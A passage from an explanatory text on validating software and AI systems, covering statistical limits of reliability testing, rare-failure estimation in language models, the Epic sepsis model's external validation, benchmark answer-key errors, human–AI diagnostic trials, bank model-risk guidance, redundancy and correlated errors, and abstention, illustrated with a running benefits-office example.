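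The software must also stay the same. If it fails once and the engineers leave it alone, they need about 6,640 demands in total to make the original claim. If they repair the fault, Littlewood advises treating the repaired program as a new one and restarting the count, because a bad repair could have made the program worse by any amount.

To show that the software confuses living claimants with dead ones in fewer than 1 claim in 1,000, the benefits office would have to audit about 4,600 claims without finding such an error. At ten minutes per claim, the audit would take about 770 hours.

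The operators of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England did carry out testing on this scale, though only after the regulators had licensed it. According to Bishop and colleagues, the software for shutting down the reactor in an emergency was originally allowed to fail on no more than 1 demand in 10,000. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because engineers could claim higher reliability for a simpler backup system, and the regulators accepted that figure. Later tests supported it with high confidence. Bishop and colleagues point out that when the regulators accepted the figure, nobody had said how confident they needed to be in it.

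### One failure in a billion hours

In civil aviation, the most critical equipment must usually have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Two papers published in journals in 1993 argued that no feasible test could show that software meets such a requirement. In an earlier conference version of one of them, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) of NASA considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. They calculated how long engineers would have to wait, on average, for the first failure.

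| Copies running at once | Expected wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Even then the engineers would have seen only one failure, which is too few to estimate a rate well. Butler and Finelli add that such systems cost so much that engineers can rarely test more than ten copies.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by estimating a program's future reliability from a test with no failures. Suppose a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, its failure rate is constant, and nobody knows anything else about it. Their formula for the probability that it runs for another *t* hours without failing is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without failing, the program therefore has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000. To have the same chance of running for a billion hours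 without failing, it would first have to run that long in testing, which would take about 114,000 years.

They then looked for other evidence that might fill the gap, and found each kind too weak. A company's record with earlier products helps only a little. If a development method has produced a sufficiently reliable system in all of *n* past projects, and one starts with no view about the method, the probability that it succeeds again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten leave a 1 in 12 chance that the next project falls short. A mathematical proof can contain mistakes, and it applies to a formal description of the program, which may not match the world. Having several versions of the program vote doesn't avoid the problem either. Butler and Finelli show that relying on the versions to fail independently would require measuring how often they fail together, and those joint failures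 must be rarer than one in a billion hours.

The argument is about what anyone can show before a system enters service. Littlewood accepts that some systems prove extremely reliable, and that the safety records of recent civil aircraft have supported their makers' claims. But he cites the loss of an Ariane 5 rocket, whose engineers were no less competent than those who built the aircraft.

### Later replies

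Faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, as Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier paper. They thought the main limit then becomes doubt about the simulation and about whether the testers recognise every failure. The lowest failure probability that anyone can show depends on the system and the evidence available about it. They rejected a common reading of their work, that nobody can ever show a probability below 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000.

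A more basic objection is that software runs are nothing like coin tosses. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, imagine a program that fails on its 65,536th run because a counter goes back to zero. The first 65,535 runs are all correct, so the reasoning behind the 4,602 result would give 99% confidence that the probability of failure is below about 1 in 14,000, but the next run is certain to fail. Likewise, a program that mishandles leap days could start on 1 March 2016 and run correctly for 35,040 hours before failing on 29 February 2020.

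These examples show that a long run without failures can be much weaker evidence than the formula implies. They don't support the claim of one failure in a billion hours, since they make testing less informative. Defenders of the statistical approach can answer that sampling dates and stored values as well as inputs would expose both faults if the sample were large enough, but the tester has to know that dates and counters matter. Standards bodies also disagree about such statistics. Daniels and Tudor note that the general safety standard IEC 61508 accepts them, while the aviation standard DO-178C does not.

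The most mathematically developed answer is conservative Bayesian inference. Bayesian methods combine test results with a prior, which describes how likely each possible failure rate seemed before the test. A prior could include all the evidence about design and development that test results leave out, but few experts can honestly state a probability for every possible rate. Bishop and colleagues ask the expert for only one belief, then find the most pessimistic prior consistent with it.

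Suppose the expert is 99% confident that a system fails on fewer than 5 demands in 10,000. Before any testing, the pessimist assumes a 99% chance that the system fails on exactly 5 in 10,000 and a 1% chance that it fails every time. The overall probability of failure is then 0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.010495, or about 1%. A single demand handled without failure shows that the system does not fail every time. After 50 such demands, the remaining possibility that raises the estimate most is a system that fails on about 2% of demands, but such a system would probably have failed by now. The worst-case probability of failure therefore drops to 0.000573, close to the expert's original figure of 0.0005.

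That is a large gain from 50 demands, and nearly all of it comes from the prior. By the rule of three, 50 demands without a failure can't by themselves rule out a failure probability of 6%. If the expert's 99% came from admiring the developers' methods, the result would reflect his overconfidence. The worst-case figure also never falls below 0.0005, however long testing continues, unless he can add something, such as a probability that the system contains no faults at all. The absence of faults is plausible for a very simple device that engineers have analysed closely, but not for software that gets 2% of benefit claims wrong.

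Researchers have since extended the method. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies it to self-driving cars and finds that limited prior knowledge can support useful claims. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies it to a vehicle that moves to a new setting after operating without failures elsewhere. In its example, an assessor starts with 80% confidence that the failure rate meets a strict target, and has good reason to think that the new setting is no harder. After 200 scenarios without failures in the new setting, the method gives 84.4% confidence that the failure rate meets a looser limit. Another 1,000 such scenarios from the old setting raise this confidence only to 89.9%, and more would add little because the assessor's starting beliefs limit how high it can go.

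Salako and Muhammad (2025) stress in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that a prior is conservative only for a particular claim. The prior that gives the worst case for the next demand may not give the worst case for the next thousand, so an assessor has to redo the calculation for each claim.

In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) also allow for doubt about whether the test runs are independent. Surprisingly, they find that if the assessor's confidence before the test is too low, a long series of runs without failure will eventually reduce it. One possible explanation is that a perfect record can mean either that the software is good or that the runs are so alike that passing one nearly guarantees passing the next. In some of their scenarios, a few failures would have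 left the assessor more confident than none.

### Rare failures in language models

The same problem arises at a larger scale with language models, because millions of people may use the same one. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains that if a failure is much rarer than 1 in *n*, then *n* samples will almost always contain none, so they can't distinguish a probability of 1 in 10 billion from one 10 billion times smaller.

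A tester who can see a model's internal workings or its output probabilities can use more information than whether it failed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), researchers estimated how likely the model was to give a harmful answer to each test question, even when it had not given one. They measured how the highest of these probabilities grew as the set of questions got larger, and extrapolated from 1,000 questions to forecast the worst cases among 100,000. The forecasts were accurate for a range of behaviours, though they could depend heavily on which questions the researchers used.

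Another approach is to break a rare event into stages. If 1 answer in 100 goes a quarter of the way towards a failure, 1 in 100 of those gets halfway, and so on for four stages, the failure has a probability of 1 in 100 million. A tester who restarts from the answers that got furthest needs only a few thousand samples at each stage. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses this type of method for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses signals from inside the model to decide which half-written answers to sample further.

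A tester can use these methods to estimate probabilities too low for Butler and Finelli's black-box tests to measure. The tester still has to define the failure in advance and choose the distribution of inputs. If the benefits office used a chatbot, it might estimate how often the chatbot gives claimants the wrong appeal deadline, but it would get no estimate for kinds of mistake nobody had thought to define.

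## Why do systems that passed validation still fail in use?

A system that passes validation has done well on a particular set of cases, scored against a particular set of answers, usually with nobody acting on its output. Any of these conditions can change when a buyer starts using the system. Developers and buyers therefore test in stages, each closer to real use and usually more expensive than the last.

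### From old files to live decisions

For the benefits office's software, the stages would look like this.

| Stage | What the testers do | Errors it can expose | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data | Score the software on past claims that the developers set aside while building it | Overfitting, where the software has learned quirks of the claims it was built on | Anything that all the developers' claims share, including wrong answers |
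| External validation | Score it on another office's claims | Dependence on one office's forms, habits and mix of claimants | Every other office |
| Later data | Score it on claims made after those used to build it | Decay as rules, jobs and claimants change | Changes that haven't happened yet |
| Silent running | Feed it live claims and record its recommendations without showing them to caseworkers | Missing, late or garbled data | What caseworkers do with the recommendations |
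| Trial with users | Show the recommendations to a random half of the caseworkers and compare the two groups' decisions | Over-reliance, under-reliance and extra work | Rare failures, other workloads and habits that take years to form |

Testing on held-out data gives the weakest assurance because developers usually treat past decisions as the right answers. If caseworkers spent years wrongly refusing one kind of claim, software that repeats their mistake is scored as correct.

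External validation can produce a different error rate even when the software treats each kind of claim exactly as before, because the mix of claims may differ. The office's software now errs on 0.5% of employees' claims and 8% of self-employed people's claims. One in five claimants is self-employed, so the machine error rate, *e*, is 2%. In a town where half the claimants are self-employed, *e* would be 4.25%.

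Running software silently on live cases, without showing caseworkers its recommendations, can reveal problems that tests on old files miss. An old file may include a payslip that somebody added after the decision, but live software has to make its recommendation without it. Testers who compare the silent recommendations with caseworkers' decisions measure agreement with existing practice, and the software and the caseworkers may both be wrong. The testers still have to establish the right answers for a sample of cases.

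### A sepsis warning that came too late

Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to many American hospitals, developed a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. It used data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1.

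In 2021 Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They examined 38,455 stays at their own hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis, and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, the results were:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
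| **No alert** | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |

The model's sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases it flagged, was 33%. It raised an alert on 18% of all stays, and about seven in eight of those alerts were for patients without sepsis. Doctors had already recognised many of the sepsis cases, and only 183 of the patients it correctly flagged had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 stays with an alert. A hospital that relied on the alerts would have made many omission errors and, if it investigated every alert, would have spent most of that effort on false alarms.

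Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures seems to come from timing. Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the onset of sepsis, because a warning is of little use afterwards. When they also counted scores from the next three hours, the AUC rose to 0.80, within Epic's range. Epic had also defined sepsis using billing codes, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria as well. In addition, the model drew on doctors' own actions, such as ordering antibiotics. A score that rises after a doctor orders treatment for sepsis can look accurate in old records, but by then the doctor already suspects sepsis.

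Epic objected that the study left out the tuning hospitals need to do before using the model. This is a fair objection to the results for sensitivity and the number of alerts, since a lower threshold would have caught more cases and raised more false alarms. The objection is weaker for the AUC, which summarises performance at every threshold. To raise the AUC, a hospital would have to change the model itself, for example by retraining it on local data.

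The health news site STAT reported in 2022 that Epic had revised its definition of sepsis onset, made its sepsis model less dependent on antibiotic orders and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. In 2024 another Michigan team, Kamran and colleagues, tested the original version using only scores from before doctors had begun to act on a suspicion of sepsis, and found that it did about as well as a coin toss. Neither Michigan study tested the revised version, and a hospital that trains it on its own patients has in effect a new model to validate.

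### When the answer key is wrong

The people who build a test can also make mistakes. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects, which AI developers have used to compare their models. In each task, a model must write a change that fixes a reported problem, and automated tests accept or reject it. OpenAI released the set in 2024 and called it "Verified" because software developers had screened an earlier collection for faulty tasks.

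In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit concluding that a coding benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. The auditors examined 138 tasks, 27.6% of the set, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. They also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" that September.

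The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which the auditors picked because models often failed them and faulty tests were most likely to turn up there. That is about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full set of 500 if all the others were sound. The audit was also poorly suited to finding tests that are too lenient and accept wrong solutions, because these would mostly affect tasks that models pass.

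Tests that reject correct work lower a model's score, and problems it has seen before raise it, but these errors don't cancel out. A model that solves every problem in its own way could fail most of the 82 faulty tasks and score about 84%. A less capable model that has memorized the published fixes could score higher. A buyer who compared only the scores would choose the second model, which might perform poorly on the buyer's own code because it has never seen it.

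The benefits office faces a smaller version of this problem when it audits 1,000 claims, 20 of which the software got wrong. If the auditors misjudge 1% of the claims the software got right, they will record about ten false errors, a third of all the errors they report. At the earlier error rate of 10%, the same rate of misjudgment would have added only nine false errors to 100 real ones. The answers used to test a system therefore need more checking as the system improves.

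### The software improves but the decisions don't

Even an accurate test of the software measures only part of what an institution will use. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 American doctors to use either the usual sources, such as medical reference sites, or those sources plus GPT-4, then a leading language model. Each doctor had an hour for up to six written cases. The cases, which the researchers had adapted from real patients, had never been public, so the model could not have seen them in training.

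Graders who did not know which group a doctor was in scored both the diagnosis and the reasoning. Doctors earned points for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against each one, and sensible next steps.

| | Median score per case |
|---|---|
| Doctors with the usual sources | 74% |
| Doctors who could also use GPT-4 | 76% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% |

After adjustment, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 2 percentage points higher than doctors without it (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so the trial can't exclude a modest benefit. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, though that interval was also wide (2 to 30). A hospital that bought GPT-4 because it scored 92% alone would have had little reason to expect that doctors using it would score 76%.

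All 22 doctors whose transcripts survived had consulted GPT-4. But the researchers had refined their own instructions to the model over several attempts, so the 92% may partly reflect their skill at writing them. Goh and colleagues suggest that training doctors to write better instructions might help. The doctors may also have rejected good suggestions, as people did in the experiments where they gave AI advice too little weight. The trial's scores don't distinguish between these explanations. They also don't give the rate at which doctors accept wrong advice, *a*, because the researchers did not plant errors. GPT-4 is long out of date, and a newer model might well score higher alone, but that would not by itself close the gap between the model and the people using it.

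Later reviews found small and uncertain gains for people working with AI. *Impact of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems on Diagnostic Accuracy* (2026) pooled five randomised trials, four of AI that reads medical images and one of software that suggests diagnoses. The trials had 12,657 participants, most of them patients. Accuracy improved by an average of 0.18 standard deviations, which would put a typical clinician with AI ahead of about 57% of clinicians without it. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.003 to 0.362, and the gain was no longer statistically significant when the reviewers left out the trial with the largest effect. The prediction interval for a new setting ran from about −0.24 to 0.60, so AI could lower accuracy in some settings.

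The review's average gain of 0.18 across the five trials is hard to reconcile with the 0.38 it gives for the four imaging trials together. The fifth trial found almost no gain, but with only 58 participants, it was too small to pull the average down that far under ordinary weighting. The subgroup figures are therefore a poor basis for deciding which kinds of AI work.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, reviewed ten studies of language models. In two that scored diagnosis and treatment together, clinicians with a model did about 5 percentage points better than clinicians without one. The prediction interval ran from 32 points worse to 41 points better, so those two results are of very little use for predicting the effect at another hospital. In studies that also tested the model alone, clinicians using the model did not always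 do better than the model by itself.

These results show that a vendor's accuracy figure is no substitute for measuring the accuracy of the people using the product. They don't show that hospitals should remove the clinicians, because a written case already contains the relevant findings, whereas somebody has to examine a real patient and notice what matters.

### Effective challenge in banks

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan and how much capital to hold. Two American bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* in 2011. The guidance, known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7, gives two main reasons why models cause harm: a model can be wrong, or people can use a sound model for something it doesn't suit.

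The 2011 US "Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management" takes "effective challenge" as its guiding principle and defines it as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. These people need incentives to look for faults, the competence to find them and enough influence to make somebody act. Validators should generally have had no part in developing or using the model, and no stake in whether it passes.

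The principle concerned banks, but it helps explain the failures of Robodebt and Horizon. The government lawyers who doubted Robodebt early on were competent to challenge it but did not have the influence. The postmasters had an incentive to dispute Horizon's figures, but they lacked the technical records. At the benefits office, even a skilled validator would have the wrong incentives if she reported to the manager who promised the savings.

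Under the 2011 guidance from the Federal Reserve and OCC, validators check whether a model's design makes sense, monitor the model in use, and compare its outputs with what later happened (outcomes analysis). Back-testing is a form of outcomes analysis that uses data from a period the developers did not draw on. If a model forecasts defaults over a year, the bank has to wait a year to see whether it was right. The guidance stated that good results on held-out data were no substitute for back-testing.

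Outcomes analysis is incomplete when the model's output determines which outcomes anyone sees. A bank finds out whether the people it lent to repaid, but not whether the people it refused would have repaid.

The regulators also wanted banks to record every case in which staff overrode a model and check how it turned out. If overrides consistently improve the results, the model probably needs work. In the benefits example, caseworkers override about 1,090 recommendations a year and are right about 600 of them, or 55%. That is evidence that the software has faults worth finding and that caseworkers need help telling good recommendations from bad ones.

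Several warnings in the 2011 guidance directly concern overconfidence. Users are less likely to question a result that benefits them, and may conclude that a model is safe because its decisions look favourable to the bank. Risk estimates can become too optimistic in good times. Agreement with a benchmark model counts in a model's favour but can give a "false degree of comfort". A bank that buys a model has to validate its own use of it, even if the vendor won't reveal the code.

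The regulators replaced this guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps effective challenge, outcomes analysis and the validation of vendors' products, but it is much shorter and less demanding. In 2011 regulators wanted banks to review each model at least once a year, but the timing now depends on the model and how the bank uses it. Regulators expect the new guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that banks will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from the guidance, although regulators can still act against unlawful or unsafe practices.

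The guidance's definition of a model is also narrower, excluding rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. Like the EU's AI Act, it would probably not cover a rule such as Robodebt's averaging. The guidance also excludes generative AI, such as chatbots, and agentic AI, which can take actions without a person approving each one.

The OCC addressed those systems in November 2026 in a framework for its bank examiners. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the OCC recognises that validating a system once may not be enough if it can answer the same question differently or changes when a vendor updates it. Examiners may also look at whether human reviewers have the information, authority and practical ability to intervene. PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook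 for Reviewing AI* (2026) cites another law firm's analysis that a person who just clicks "approve" doesn't count as real oversight. Like the April guidance, the framework creates no new requirements for banks.

All these documents record what supervisors consider good practice. They contain no figures on whether banks that follow them have fewer model failures, so they are better evidence about what to check than about how much checking helps.

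### Can a validation certificate create over-trust?

A system is validated under specific conditions, but a certificate reduces them to the word "validated." For example, the validators may know that they tested last year's version of the software on employees' claims, with unhurried staff and one alert threshold. A caseworker who hears only that the software is "validated" may assume that this covers the current version and a self-employed claimant.

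A caseworker may also check the software's decisions less after it has been validated. Suppose validation leads the developers to repair some faults, so that the software's error rate, *e*, falls from 2% to 1.5%, but the certificate raises the share of errors that get past caseworkers, *a*, from 70% to 95%. The software now makes 1,500 errors a year instead of 2,000, but 1,425 of them reach claimants, compared with 1,400 before.

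Caseworkers who trust the software more should also overturn fewer of its correct recommendations. If they still overturn 0.5% of them, as before, total wrong decisions rise from 1,890 to about 1,918. If they overturn only 0.1%, the total falls to about 1,524. A certificate can therefore increase over-reliance and still reduce the number of wrong decisions. To know whether wrong decisions rose or fell, the office has to measure again, after announcing the result, how often caseworkers overturn correct and incorrect recommendations.

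These acceptance rates are invented, and the size of the real effect is uncertain. To measure it, researchers would have to tell a random half of a system's users that the system had passed validation, then compare how many of its errors each half accepted. Some effect seems likely, but none of the experiments on automation bias described so far measured it this way.

Institutions have used outside assurance to dismiss complaints, as Australian ministers did with the Ombudsman's report on Robodebt. In court, Horizon's assurance came from the legal presumption that computers work properly, which required no test. The word "Verified" in the programming benchmark's name was better justified, because people had checked the tasks, but they had missed many of the faults.

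People also trust systems that have no certificate, as the arresting officer did in Reno, so withholding certificates wouldn't solve the problem. A certificate would be more useful if it stated its own limits. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC wanted banks' validation reports to clearly summarize a model's main limitations and assumptions. They wanted banks' model inventories to list any restrictions on a model's use and how long the bank expected it to remain valid. They also advised banks not to use a model with significant deficiencies, or to use it only under very tight constraints, until those deficiencies were resolved. Even the looser 2026 guidance warns that "material model risk can remain" after rigorous validation.

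A one-page certificate would be enough for the benefits office. It could name the software version and the months in which the office tested it. It should also give the software's error rate and the share of errors that caseworkers let through, with separate figures for employees and self-employed people. The certificate would lapse whenever the benefit rules changed or the vendor updated the software, and caseworkers would then have no current figures to rely on until the office tested again.

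## How do reliability engineering and robustness measures limit the harm?

Engineers who build safety-critical equipment assume that some faults will survive testing and that some operators will trust the equipment too much. They therefore try to make the equipment fail less often, make its failures visible, and limit the damage from failures nobody sees in time. At the benefits office, the software gets 2% of 100,000 claims a year wrong and caseworkers accept 70% of those errors, so 1,400 wrong decisions get past review each year. The office can lower that number by reducing the machine error rate, *e*, or the share of errors that caseworkers accept, *a*. It can also reduce the harm each wrong decision does.

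### Listing what could go wrong

In a failure mode and effects analysis, a team goes through the parts of a process and lists how each could fail, what would follow, and how anyone would find out. A short analysis for the benefits office might look like this.

| Part | How it could fail | Effect on the claimant | How the office would find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income data from employers | It arrives a month late | The office pays her too little | She complains |
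| Check against the death register | It matches her to someone who died | All her benefits stop | She answers the warning letter |
| Recommendation | It is a wrong refusal | She loses £3,000 on average | A caseworker overrides it, or she appeals |
| Caseworker's review | He approves it without opening the file | The error stands | An audit |
| Letters | They go to an old address | She misses the deadline for an appeal | The post comes back and somebody opens it |

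Teams often score each row from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores. The product is a crude guide because the scores are only rankings. A failure that scores 10 for severity and 2 for each of the others gets 40, while one that scores 4 on everything gets 64, even though the first might leave someone homeless. The table's last column is often more useful than the scores. In three of the five rows, the office relies at least partly on the claimant to discover its mistake, as the Australian government did under Robodebt.

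A fault tree works in the other direction, from one bad outcome down to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Here is one for the second row of the table, with invented numbers.

- The office stops a living claimant's benefits. All three of these must happen:
  - The software matches her to a death record. Either cause is enough:
    - The death register contains a mistake (5 claims a year).
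    - The office has merged her record with a dead person's (15 claims a year).
  - A caseworker approves the stop (70%).
  - She does not answer the warning letter in time (10%).

The analyst adds the numbers where either cause alone is enough and multiplies where every event must happen, which gives (5 + 15) × 0.7 × 0.1 = 1.4 people a year.

Multiplying assumes that the failures are unrelated. But a merged record may well contain the dead person's address, so the warning letter would never reach the claimant. The 15 merged records would then produce 15 × 0.7 = 10.5 wrongful stops, raising the yearly total from 1.4 to about 11. A second letter to the same address would not help, but a call to the number on the claimant's latest claim might. Like seeded errors, a fault tree covers only the failures that somebody has thought of.

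### Redundancy and shared failures

The merged record makes two safeguards fail at once. Shared failures like this also limit how much redundancy helps, where redundancy means using more than one component or check for the same job. Two checks that each miss 10% of errors will together miss 1% if their misses are unrelated, but they will still miss 10% if every error that gets past the first also gets past the second.

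Most pairs of checks fall in between. Suppose 2% of errors get past every check because the income figure in the file is wrong, and the checks miss the remaining errors independently. Each check still misses 10% overall, but two together miss about 2.7% and three miss just over 2%, and adding more checks can't bring the rate below 2%.

Engineers have good reasons to expect hardware components to wear out independently of one another. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli accept this assumption for components that have separate housings, separate power supplies and adequate shielding. They reject it for design mistakes, which come from human reasoning. In their example, three programs run once a second and vote on the output, and each program fails on one run in a million. If the programs fail independently, the chance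 that the vote goes wrong in a given hour is about 1 in 93 million. Without that assumption, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100.

Testing can't easily show whether two programs fail independently. Suppose that each program fails about once in 100,000 hours, and that both fail together once in 10 million hours. That is about 1,000 times as often as independence would predict, yet a 100-year test would probably not catch them failing together.

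### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Knight and Leveson reported the best-known experiment on this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities each write their own version of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They ran every version on a million random test cases and compared the results with those of a program that others had already tested heavily.

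Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on only about 126 tests. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program, and the shared ones tended to be subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong result only in borderline cases. Others checked for only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson didn't think the specification caused these faults. They concluded that a system that relies on redundancy may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that redundancy is useless.

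Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. It used the same specification and 69 combinations of coding tool, language model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed a 200-case entry test. In the million main tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Using a different tool or programming language did not remove the overlap. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them.

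Ron and colleagues nevertheless argue that redundancy is useful. They tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, with each group voting on the answer. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group.

Most of that fall came from eliminating isolated failures, and voting did much less to reduce failures that several programs shared. The published counts imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 tests, and that one of these 18 also failed on about 10,000 others. Failures on the 419 shared tests account for 157 of the single-program average of 387, and other failures account for the remaining 230. Voting eliminated almost all of the 230, because two correct programs outvote a faulty one. It reduced the 157 only to about 131, because nearly a third of the groups contained at least two programs with the shared fault. Both experiments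 used a single small problem, so these proportions may not hold for other software.

### Different AI models, same wrong answers

AI models from different companies can make the same mistakes, so an office that uses one to check another may not get an independent check. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies, so a buyer who picks the two best models may get less of a second opinion than expected.

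Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of this. If the key is wrong, accurate models will all give the right answer and be marked wrong, which looks like a shared error.

Forecasting avoids that problem because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happens. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions. Earlier research typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but on different questions, so the comparison is only rough. If three forecasters are equally good and their errors have a correlation of *r*, the average of their forecasts has (1 + 2*r*)/3 of the error variance of a single forecast. That is 47% at a correlation of 0.2 and 85% at 0.77, so the second and third models add little.

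Voting had the same problem in a test of legal knowledge. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The most accurate model got 90.5% right, while a majority vote of all 15 got 84.3%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often failed to select it. Still, the average model got only about 75% right, so voting would help a buyer who doesn't know which model is best, even though using the best model alone would be more accurate. The paper's conclusion that voting doesn't help therefore seems too strong.

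Disagreement between the models is more informative than the result of the vote. All 15 models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on only 5, so unanimous answers were right at least 95% of the time. On the remaining questions, the vote was right a little under 80% of the time. An office could accept unanimous answers and have a person check the rest, although here the person would have to check about two thirds of the questions.

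Some older systems ran two programs and switched to a safe state when they disagreed. Knight and Leveson describe how the Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected, and backup procedures allowed the crew to land safely. A Swedish railway turned its signals red when its two programs disagreed. These designs work without determining which program is right, as long as there is a safe state to fall back on. They don't help when both programs make the same mistake.

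### Probabilities and abstention

A single model can also provide a warning if it gives a probability with each answer. The model is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it rates 80% likely to be correct are right. The benefits office could check this by grouping its audited claims into bands by probability. If 200 of the software's recommendations fall in the 80% to 90% band, about 170 should be right.

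A model's probabilities, like a person's trust, need resolution as well as calibration. Software that gave every recommendation a 98% probability of being right would be perfectly calibrated at the office, but caseworkers couldn't use that number to decide which claims to check. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that neural networks' scores may look like probabilities without matching how often the answers are right. Developers can adjust the scores using fresh data, but this usually leaves the answers unchanged and so doesn't lower *e*.

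With abstention, the system gives no recommendation when its highest probability is too low. Suppose the office's software refers 5% of claims to a caseworker, and those 5,000 claims contain half of its 2,000 errors. The other 95,000 claims contain the remaining 1,000 errors. If caseworkers still accept 70% of these errors, 700 get through, half the original 1,400. Caseworkers may also make mistakes on the referred claims, which are likely to be hard. If they get 8% of those 5,000 claims wrong, that adds 400 errors and brings the total to 1,100. If they get 14% wrong, the total returns to 1,400 and the office gains nothing.

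The calculation also assumes that *a* stays at 70% for the remaining claims, but caseworkers may treat a claim as safe if the software didn't refer it. If they accepted all 1,000 of the remaining errors, the office would be better off only if caseworkers got fewer than 8% of the referred claims wrong. Fully checking 5,000 claims at ten minutes each would take about 830 hours.

Abstention depends on the system giving lower probabilities when it is wrong, and the recent evidence on language models is discouraging. Manrique and colleagues also asked their 15 models 737 legal questions that required written answers. Automated graders scored how directly each answer addressed the question and how well it matched an expert's answer. Across the models, the two scores had a correlation of −0.46, so models that scored higher for directness tended to be less correct. Only about half of the legal provisions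 the models cited were correct, and the rest were the wrong provision or did not exist.

The instructions required every answer to cite a legal source and gave the models no way to decline. The study therefore shows that fluent, relevant answers are a poor sign of accuracy, but not whether the models could have identified their own mistakes if asked for a probability.

An office can't safely rely on a second model to grade the first. When Kim and colleagues used one model to judge others, it marked wrong answers as right whenever it made the same mistake. Judges consistently overrated models less accurate than themselves, and sometimes inflated scores more for models from the same company. A judge also can't credit a right answer to a question it gets wrong itself. The office would still need human-checked answers to measure the judge's error.

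### Conformal prediction, step by step

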